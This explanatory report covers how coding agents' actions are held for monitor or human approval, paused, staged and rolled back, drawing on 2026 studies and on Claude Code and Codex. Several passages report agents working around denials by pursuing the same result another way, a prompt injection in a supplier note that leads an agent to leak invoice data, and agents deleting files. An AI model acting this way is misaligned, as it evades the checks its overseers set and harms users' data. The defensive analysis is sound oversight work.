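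Auto mode also limits the damage that old allow rules can do. When a user turns it on, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let through almost any command, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules stay in force. A rule that allows one testing command is usually harmless, though it may also allow an unexpected option that makes the command destructive. Cautious users can suspend all their allow rules for shell commands, though this means more waiting.

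OpenAI advises users who face too many reviews to adjust the sandbox and write precise rules, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent needs. This reduces the number of reviews without making the reviewer more permissive. AWS would forbid blanket permissions and have people periodically reconfirm standing permissions for riskier actions. An organisation can also take the decision away from individual users. At OpenAI, administrators require Codex to run inside the sandbox, and employees cannot override the setting.

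### Agents that keep trying after a denial

An agent may also respond to a denial by trying to get the same result another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions. To discourage such workarounds, Codex and Claude Code both send the agent an instruction with each denial. Codex tells its agent not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, to continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. Claude Code's instruction is similar.

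Instructions may fail, so both products also count denials.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row that trigger the limit | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 20 in a session | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user to approve actions | Codex warns the user and ends the turn |

A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message from the user.

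Limits on retries matter because each new attempt gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If a monitor missed 17% of harmful attempts and its mistakes were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). In practice, the risk should be lower because a monitor that has refused an action will probably refuse a similar one. The difference may be smaller if the agent changes its approach after each denial.

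False positives can trigger the limits too. At a rate of 0.4%, Claude Code would reach 20 mistaken denials after about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could bring in the user even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Codex's rule is less sensitive to the length of a task because it looks for ten denials within 50 reviews. The reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot denied about 1% of requests, so ten denials in that span would clearly indicate a problem. The problem may still be with the monitor, since Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean that it lacks information about the organisation's systems, for example that a certain server is trusted.

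If a user is present when the agent reaches the limit on refusals, the system defers the decision to the user, who sees the action the agent wants to take. In Claude Code, approving the action restarts auto mode. An unattended run has nobody to ask, and at launch Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the action and lets the agent keep working. This prevents a few false positives from ending a long task, but it also means that reaching the limit no longer stops a persistent agent.

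## What people catch when a held action reaches them

When Claude Code's monitor refuses several actions in a row, the user has to decide about the next one. Many other agents ask the user from the start. Asking the user protects them only if they notice what is wrong with the action. In studies from 2026, people stopped from a twentieth to three quarters of harmful actions. They did worst when harmful requests were rare and they had already answered many harmless ones.

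### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic compared people with auto mode in a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

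The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode's monitor stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the monitor had sent every command it flagged to a person instead of refusing it, and people had answered as the testers did, they would have approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands, or 85%. The actual share would probably be lower, because the testers saw a routine prompt, and a warning that a monitor had objected would have made some of them check more carefully. If a person had instead checked everything the monitor allowed, they would have caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

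The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Part of this drop may reflect differences between people, since someone who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner.

Testers may be less careful in an artificial environment than programmers are with their own code. Anthropic also sells the monitor that did better in the comparison. The commands were visibly dangerous, which makes them easier for a monitor to catch. Auto mode did much worse in the independent test described earlier, where many actions were wrong only because the user had not authorised them. Users know what they meant, so they might catch more of those actions, but Anthropic's study did not test this.

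### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to approval requests as they answer more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for safe commands, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The tester study is better evidence because the right answer there was to refuse.

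For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, and the testers' results suggest that this extra care often fails when it is needed.

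Reading carefully doesn't always help, because a prompt may not contain what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). The paper gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt does not show that code.

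Attackers could exploit both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users clearly read these plans, since they reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates do not measure how well people spot harm.

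They do suggest which questions a person will answer with some thought. The user reviews a plan once per task, in ordinary language, and checks it against what they want, which they know better than any monitor does. In the example of the old branches, a plan to "delete 14 branches from the shared server" would raise the one point in doubt, whether the user meant the server. The deletion command raises the same point, but it appears in the middle of the work and looks like the twenty commands before it. A plan cannot settle everything, because the agent may later do something that is not in the plan.

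The available answers matter too. With only "yes" and "no", a user who wants to keep three of the 14 branches has to refuse the whole deletion and explain why. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that offer more options. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit an action before approving it, and the coding agent Devin accepts comments on its plans. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools also let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, since a refused agent may try another route.

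### A permitted email that completes a forbidden workflow

Sometimes no version of the command would reveal the problem, because the harm comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a company's supplier invoices. The user lets it report the results to an outside auditor, but "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to email that file to the auditor.

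The email would send the auditor the data that the user wanted to keep back, even though the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer has to connect the attachment with the rows it came from and with the original restriction to catch the problem.

The team's solution is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen supported by a monitor that keeps its own record of what the agent does. The monitor never relies on the agent's description of its actions. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor assumes that the file inherits from everything the agent read to produce it:

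sources of the new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left includes everything on the right. The rule is cautious and counts even a file that contains only totals as derived from the raw rows, so the monitor must also look at how the agent transformed those rows.

Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, the monitor returns one of three verdicts. It returns "unknown" if the record of the relevant steps is incomplete. If the record is complete, it returns "violation" when the action's combined effect would break the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

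The screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect in plain words: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the action would send it to the auditor. It does not show the verdict. The user can open the recorded steps behind the description, and then decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

### Four versions of the same request

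Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They split them into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, so each group made 120 decisions on harmful requests and 120 on harmless ones.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
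|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of all steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens, the log and the ledger, contain the same facts, but the ledger arranges them around the consequence. Volunteers approved 39 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. Adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing harmful approvals, though people decided about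 five seconds faster with it.

The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests whichever screen they used. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

More information also made people refuse more harmless requests, and they took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the ledger than with the short description. For someone who answers 100 requests a day, that adds almost half an hour, and approval fatigue would probably set in well before the hundredth request. A screen like this is practical only if most actions can be handled without it.

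### Why the two studies' catch rates differ so much

Volunteers using the ledger stopped 75.8% of harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%. The extra information explains only part of this difference. Even the volunteers who saw only a short description stopped 45%, although the testers could see the dangerous command itself.

A likely reason for the rest is how often harm occurred. Half of the requests in the ledger study were harmful, whereas a tester met only one dangerous prompt per session. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity on people who search images for targets, such as weapons in luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%, or higher, only because the targets became rarer. People can mostly still tell a target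 from a harmless object, but they demand more evidence before they say they have found one.

The volunteers also had nothing to do except judge requests, while the prompts interrupted testers who were taking part in a coding study. Neither study varied the frequency of harm or the reviewer's other work, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. Everyday use of an agent is closer to Anthropic's set-up, though harmful requests are probably even rarer in everyday use. The ledger's 75.8% should therefore be read as what people can do when they expect trouble.

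Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Majority voting increases errors whenever each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If three independent reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, a majority of them would catch only 5%. Letting any one of them stop the action would catch 35%, but it would also stop every safe action that any of them mistakenly refused.

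Another option is to make harmful requests seem less rare. Some airports project fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers added trials with known targets and gave feedback on them, students found more of the rare real targets. An agent's developers could insert fake dangerous requests that never run. In a second experiment, however, the benefit depended on how often the added targets matched the real ones, so practice with fake deletions might not help a user notice a data leak. Fake requests would also give users more prompts to review, and the number of prompts is already part of the problem.

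### Asking only about the doubtful actions

A monitor can reduce the number of prompts by approving the safe actions itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

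One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven that overreached. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and the second blocked 53.9%. The model's selection missed none of the seven and cut the prompts from 18 to ten, but people did not use the time they saved to catch more. The prompts described each action neutrally, without explaining why it might be a concern. When a monitor flags an action without giving the reason, the person has to find the problem from scratch.

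The third group blocked only about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the third group's gap with the first group remained statistically reliable, but not its gap with the second.

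Some of these approvals were not mistakes. At least 84% of people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which a real traveller might appreciate. Yan counted every action outside the original request as overreach, even if the person gladly allowed it when asked. But a third of the first group approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

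### When the monitor answers "unknown"

The ledger's monitor gives a worked example of abstention, since the operator has to choose what happens after an "unknown". Hossain and colleagues checked the monitor on 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions:

| Verdict | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 107 | 5 |
| Unknown | 6 | 2 |
| Allowed | 7 | 113 |

They then used the monitor without a human reviewer and blocked both violations and unknowns. They tested two agents, based on the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks with and without an attack. Blocking reduced the number of attacked runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 of 120 for the Llama agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the Qwen agent. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks, which lowered the Llama agent's completion rate from 86.7% to 83.3%. The figures do not separate the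 effects of blocking unknowns and blocking violations, but there were so few unknowns that blocking violations probably accounts for most of the change.

When the researchers removed part of the monitor's record, as might happen if an agent used a tool that kept no log, blocking unknowns reduced the completion rate for harmless work further, to 76.7%. The monitor also detected only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete.

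Hossain and colleagues propose sending unknowns to a person instead and naming the missing evidence. In the invoice example, the monitor might report that there is no record of which data went into report.csv. The reviewer would then know to open the file. For the branches, the monitor might report that it could not determine whether three of them exist anywhere else, and the user could ask the people who created them. This makes better use of a hold than a general request for approval, because it tells the person what to find out while the action waits.

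The researchers have not tested the proposal, and it could work poorly if harmful actions are rare. Their monitor returned "unknown" for 5% of harmful actions and 1.7% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 actions would produce about 1,670 unknowns, of which five would be harmful. This estimate is rough because the rates come from only eight unknowns, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 300 cases in a row will probably stop opening the files. Improving the records would help more than improving the reviewers, because the monitor returns more unknowns as records get worse, so people would receive the most requests when it could give them the least information.

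### Reviewing longer pieces of work

A person may have to judge an agent's finished work instead of a single action, for example before its changes go live. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of one large technology company.

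In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the child price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. In the second study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. With it, participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds using the ordinary display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But participants who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

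The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. This may explain the false confidence. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this fault by keeping an independent record, but a mistake in that record could mislead people in the same way. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice when the ledger's summary is wrong.

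In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who could program in Python. A coding agent wrote short functions for them, some with a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better sign of careful review than confidence. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference.

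Participants also saw some defects that did make the tests fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one of these, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These small samples suggest that a warning keeps people alert for only a short time. A hold that comes with a specific warning may therefore work better than general advice at the start of a session to check the agent's work.

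### How often to ask

If people's attention is limited, a system should ask for their input when an answer would be most useful. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of saving time. Many agents show their work only at the end, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each of eight steps succeeds 87.5% of the time, all eight succeed only 34% of the time (0.875⁸).

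Their method estimates the time that each possible checkpoint would take, including any later repairs:

expected time = time to check + (chance that all is well × time for the rest) + (for each step that might be the first to go wrong, its chance × time to find the error, redo the work and finish)

A program works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints with the lowest total. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. The program schedules user checks after the second and third steps, then lets the agent finish the last two before the final check.

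Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks along the way reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Nearly all of the gain came from early errors, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. For errors near the end, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. The researchers based their success rates on agents from 2025 and earlier, and better agents need fewer checks under the same formula.

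The method counts only time, so deleting a colleague's only copy of a branch counts for no more than adding the wrong item to a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include losses other than time and always require a check before high-stakes actions. The method also assumes that a user who checks a step will recognise an error in it. After a successful check, it treats all earlier steps as correct and never returns to them. Dissanayake's participants missed 61% of hidden defects. Under this method, the agent would have treated each missed defect as confirmed correct and built its next step on it.

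## Pausing, sandboxing and staging an agent's action

A reviewer who wants to open a file or ask a colleague before deciding on an action may need an hour or a weekend. The software has to hold the action that long without losing it or accidentally running it. Meanwhile the files and records that the action affects may change, so an action that was safe when the agent proposed it can be harmful by the time someone approves it.

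### How Claude Code pauses and resumes an agent

Developers can write small programs, called hooks, that Claude Code runs at set points, such as just before it uses a tool. A hook that runs before a tool is used can allow the action, deny it, ask the user or defer it. Deferral is for software that runs Claude Code in the background and has its own way of reaching people, such as a company's approval page. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the steps for deferring an action.

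1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting old branches on the server, and Claude Code runs the hook.
2. The hook answers "defer". The action does not run, and the agent's turn ends.
3. Claude Code gives the host program (the software that started it) the name of the tool and its exact input. The pending action stays in the saved session.
4. The host program shows the action to a person and waits for an answer.
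5. Once the person has decided, the host program resumes the session. Claude Code runs the hook again on the same action, and the hook now allows or denies it.

The hook runs again in step 5, so a developer can use it to check whether circumstances have changed. A hook that only passes on the person's answer doesn't make this check.

The pause itself has no time limit, but Claude Code deletes old sessions after 30 days by default. So if nobody responds to a deferred action, it never runs, just as quarantined mail is eventually deleted if nobody releases it.

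Deferral works only in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, and only when the agent proposes a single action. If it proposes several at once, Claude Code ignores the deferral, logs a warning and applies its normal permission rules. Those rules may allow the action, so a developer can't rely on deferral as the only safeguard.

A resumed session may also differ from the one that paused. Claude Code generally resumes in the permission mode a new session would have, so the host program has to set any different mode again. Notes that hooks added to the conversation before the pause come back as saved text, so a note giving the latest version of the code may now be wrong.

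### When a hook runs out of time

Instead of deferring, a developer could write a hook that sends the question to a person and waits for the reply. This is simpler, but a hook that runs a command or calls a web service times out after ten minutes by default. Claude Code then cancels the hook, discards its output and continues as if the hook had returned no decision. Claude Code's other permission checks still apply, but if the user has a rule that allows the command, it runs, even if the reviewer later refuses it.

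The same thing happens if the hook crashes or the developer mistypes the path to it. This default makes sense for the many hooks that only log or tidy things, since a broken logging script shouldn't stop an agent from working, but it is wrong for a hook meant to hold dangerous actions. Developers can change it by setting the hook's "onFailure" option to "block".

Hooks written as functions inside an application, using Anthropic's Agent SDK, behave differently. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks the action if such a hook times out before a tool runs, but by default doesn't block it if the hook crashes. A developer who moves a check from one kind of hook to the other should therefore test both failures. Older versions reported these timeouts to the agent as refusals by the user, which made unattended sessions stop and wait for input.

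### Pauses that last for months

Cloudflare, a hosting company, offers workflows that can wait months for approval without keeping an agent running. It stores the workflow's state, so the pause survives restarts and lost connections. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an expense claim that waits up to seven days for approval. The developer can schedule a reminder after four hours and pass the claim to a manager after 24.

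Cloudflare's timeout-handling example checks whether an approval arrived and stops the workflow with an error if not. Its basic example processes the expense without that check, so a developer who copies it should test what happens when seven days pass without an approval.

Cloudflare can also pause a program that an agent has written. When the program reaches a call that needs approval, the system records the call and stops the program. After approval, it reruns the program from the beginning but takes the results of completed calls from its log, so the program doesn't resend an email it has already sent. However, if the program read an account balance before the pause, it continues with the old balance, even if approval comes a week later.

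### A database change approved three days late

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. At 4 p.m. on Friday, the agent prepares a command to delete every account whose last login was more than two years ago. The command matches 1,200 accounts. The monitor holds it and sends a manager the summary "delete 1,200 dormant accounts".

On Saturday a colleague imports 300 customers from a business the company just bought. The old system did not record logins, so the import sets each customer's last login to 1 January 1970. The command now matches 1,500 accounts.

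On Monday the manager reads Friday's summary, agrees with it and approves the command. This approval is what *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls "authentic yet stale": it is genuine and the command has not changed, but running the command now deletes the accounts of 300 active customers.

An expiry time would have prevented this. If requests lapsed after 24 hours, the agent would have had to run its count again on Monday, and the manager would have seen 1,500 accounts instead of 1,200. But expiry only limits how stale an approval can become. If the import had finished at 5 p.m. on Friday and the manager had approved at 6 p.m., the request would still have been valid.

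The company could also make the approval valid for only one use of the exact command, or check the database again just before the deletion. It could check whether anything in the customer table has changed, or whether the command would still delete the same 1,200 accounts and all of them are still dormant. The table shows how each method would handle five possible events.

| Event after the request | Exact command, usable once | Any change to the table blocks | Same 1,200 accounts, still dormant |
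|---|---|---|---|
| The import adds 300 matching accounts | Runs | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone corrects a customer's phone number | Runs | Blocks needlessly | Runs |
| The agent changes two years to one | Blocks | Runs | Blocks |
| The connection drops after the deletion and the agent sends the command again | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Lawyers record in another table that one account must be kept | Runs | Runs | Runs |

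No single method covers every event. Checking the accounts works best here, but the system still deletes the account the lawyers want to keep, because nobody told it to look in the other table.

### Approvals that work once

Several designs from 2026 tie an approval to more than the text of the command. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which ties an approval to a specific result and to the state of the data when it was given. If someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer works. EffectMatch also marks the approval as used before it starts the payment, so a retry or a second copy of the agent can't pay the invoice again.

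*RevGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to document editing. The agent produces a preview, and the system calculates an identifier from the original document, the rules for the edit and the proposed text. The edit goes through only if the identifier still matches. If someone else has changed the document since the preview, the agent has to prepare a new preview.

A system can check several details of an approval and still miss that a file has changed since the agent asked to edit it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with live models. One session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. A second session then got approval for a different change and saved it. When the first approval came through, the system checked who was asking, which file was involved, the type of operation and whether the permissions had changed, but not whether the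 file had changed. It then overwrote the newer version. This happened in the only run that got past the check, so the test shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

### Checking the conditions again at release

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how well different final checks distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They wrote 16 kinds of action, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and ran them on a real database while another program changed the data. In one example, an agent is about to put a data snapshot into use because it has passed validation. The action becomes unsafe if the snapshot then fails validation, but remains safe if someone only updates an audit number.

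The table gives the results for 1,600 cases in which the change was harmless.

| Final check | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% |

All three checks prevented every unsafe action that the researchers had written conditions for. The 80% depends on how often the test changed the record itself, so the second check would cause far fewer needless blocks on a record that people rarely edit. The third check depends on a complete list of conditions. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not mention, all five got through.

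The check and the action also have to happen as one step. If a program checks the data and then sends the command separately, the data can change in between. When the researchers timed a change to fall in that gap, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same as with no check.

The software should also keep its own record of what the agent saw. In another test, the models had to state the version number of the record they had read, and the database checked that number. Suppose a model reads version 17 but reports 18. If a harmful change then creates version 18, the numbers match and the action goes ahead. This caused unsafe actions in 4.9% of cases. Most came from Phi-4-mini, a small model that gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number more reliably, with unsafe actions in at most 1.1% of cases. There were no unsafe actions when the software recorded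 the version itself.

When someone else runs a service, a system usually can't check an approval and carry out the action in one step. *Matoi* (2026) reports a trial with GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Its system checks the approval immediately before sending a request, but GitHub carries out the request some time later. If the user withdraws the approval in between, the system can't recall the request. This would apply to deleting branches.

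### Setting something aside during the wait

A final check prevents harm, but it can waste the reviewer's work. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. An agent asks to transfer one more credit, and the request goes to a manager. While the manager is deciding, another agent spends the last credit. The final check correctly stops the first agent's transfer, but only after the manager has approved it.

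Peng and Wu tested this with simulated approvals that took one second. In the main comparison, 10% of transfers needed approval, and other transfers competed for the same budgets. With only a final check, every pending approval became invalid before it could take effect, because the test was set up so that a competing transfer always arrived first. When the system reserved the money at the time of the request, every approval survived, and the system refused competing transfers immediately. In practice, the share of approvals lost would depend on how many agents share a budget and how long reviewers take.

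Reservations suit money, stock and seats, because others can still use whatever isn't reserved. They would work badly for the customer database. The company would have to lock 1,200 accounts to guarantee that they stayed the same from Friday to Monday, and a customer who came back on Sunday could not log in. A reservation also needs an expiry time, or a forgotten request keeps the money reserved indefinitely.

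### What a sandbox can contain

A system can stage an action by carrying it out on a copy and applying the result only after approval. This works well for files, branches and databases, because the system can copy them and throw the copy away. Codex's default sandbox limits where the agent can write but keeps what it writes, so it doesn't stage the agent's actions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes. The agent sees its own edits and deletions, but the original files stay unchanged until the user accepts them. YoloFS also records what each command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier point. These features are useful when a command's name doesn't show what it does.

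Of the reported incidents in the same study with a known outcome, 40% caused permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report serious accidents than trivial ones, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Most incidents involved overwritten or deleted files, which staging could have protected. But 17% were leaks of passwords and other secrets, and discarding a staged copy does not help once an attacker has read them.

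A simpler approach is to log changes and reverse them afterwards. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent with an undo command. Its basic log covers only files the agent changed with its own editing tools, so it can't restore a folder that a shell command deleted. So OpenDev also saves a snapshot of the project to a hidden repository, separate from the user's own, at every step that changes files.

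A system can't try out messages, payments and requests to other organisations on a copy, but it can delay them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a task as one transaction. The system makes file changes in a private copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and releases both only after checking the task as a whole.

In one of their examples, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the company's chat. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message might reveal the key. Because the message is still in the outbox, the system can trace where its contents came from before anyone reads it. But nobody can reply to a message in an outbox, so if the agent needs a colleague's answer to continue, staging the question only stops the work.

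Once an agent has sent a message or payment, the most anyone can do is compensate for it, for example with a correction or refund. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction so that if a task fails to meet its conditions, the system must reverse or compensate for the task's effects. Few systems do either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes.

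A crash makes this harder, because it may be unclear afterwards whether a payment went out. If the system tries again, it may pay twice. Cordon resends something it has already dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it leaves a record so that someone can sort out the problem.

### How a trial run can mislead

A trial run is informative only if the copy behaves like the original. The customer deletion might run without problems on a copy with no connection to the mail server, while on the real database each deletion might trigger a goodbye email to the customer. The copy may also be much smaller, so a command that takes two seconds there could block the real table for twenty minutes.

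Cordon deliberately leaves several large or busy folders out of its sandbox snapshots to keep copying fast. These include .git, which stores the project's local branches. A reviewer who used such a snapshot to check a deletion of local branches would probably not see that any were gone.

A sandbox can also make a safe action fail. In 41 of the 290 reports behind YoloFS, the sandbox either blocked tests, builds or access to graphics chips, or failed to protect files that the agent was allowed to change. When a command fails in a sandbox, many products offer to run it again outside it. After seeing this offer enough times, users turn the sandbox off.

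Zheng and colleagues first tested their checks in a simulator, where the checks prevented every unsafe action. The problem with models giving the wrong version number appeared only when the researchers replayed the same proposals on a real database.

A system could reduce the risk by telling the reviewer what the sandbox trial left out. If the report says "Deleted 1,200 accounts; email and billing not connected", the reviewer has a reason to ask what those two systems would do. But someone has to know about the connections to list them. Even a perfect copy of the real system would not show whether the user wanted the deletion, just as testing an attachment does not show whether the bank account number in it is genuine.

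### Tests of staging and rollback

The developers of YoloFS gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but YoloFS still staged them, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and asked the user fewer questions.

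So an agent can repair much of its own damage if it can see what a command did. But in the three remaining tasks, the user has to notice the problem in the final review, and the studies in the previous section suggest that people often won't.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each contained a dangerous combination of steps. Without protection, the agent caused harm in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes, output filters and checks on single commands, stopped 14. In one task, a clean-up command deleted many files inside a folder the agent was allowed to use. A sandbox would permit this, but Cordon counted the staged deletions and stopped the task because there were too many.

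The perfect score is weak evidence of how well Cordon would work in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for and made their own versions of the competing defences. Cordon also protects only actions that pass through it, so it can't check or roll back changes that a plug-in makes to data by another route.

Their rollback test is more generally useful. They ran each of five scripted failures three times, undid the damage and checked whether the work could continue.

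| Method | Median time to undo | Differences left (median) | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git, the version control software that most programmers use, cannot undo everything an agent does to a project. Its restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git was not yet tracking. Adding the clean command removed those files, but it could not undo the agent's changes to file permissions in one task.

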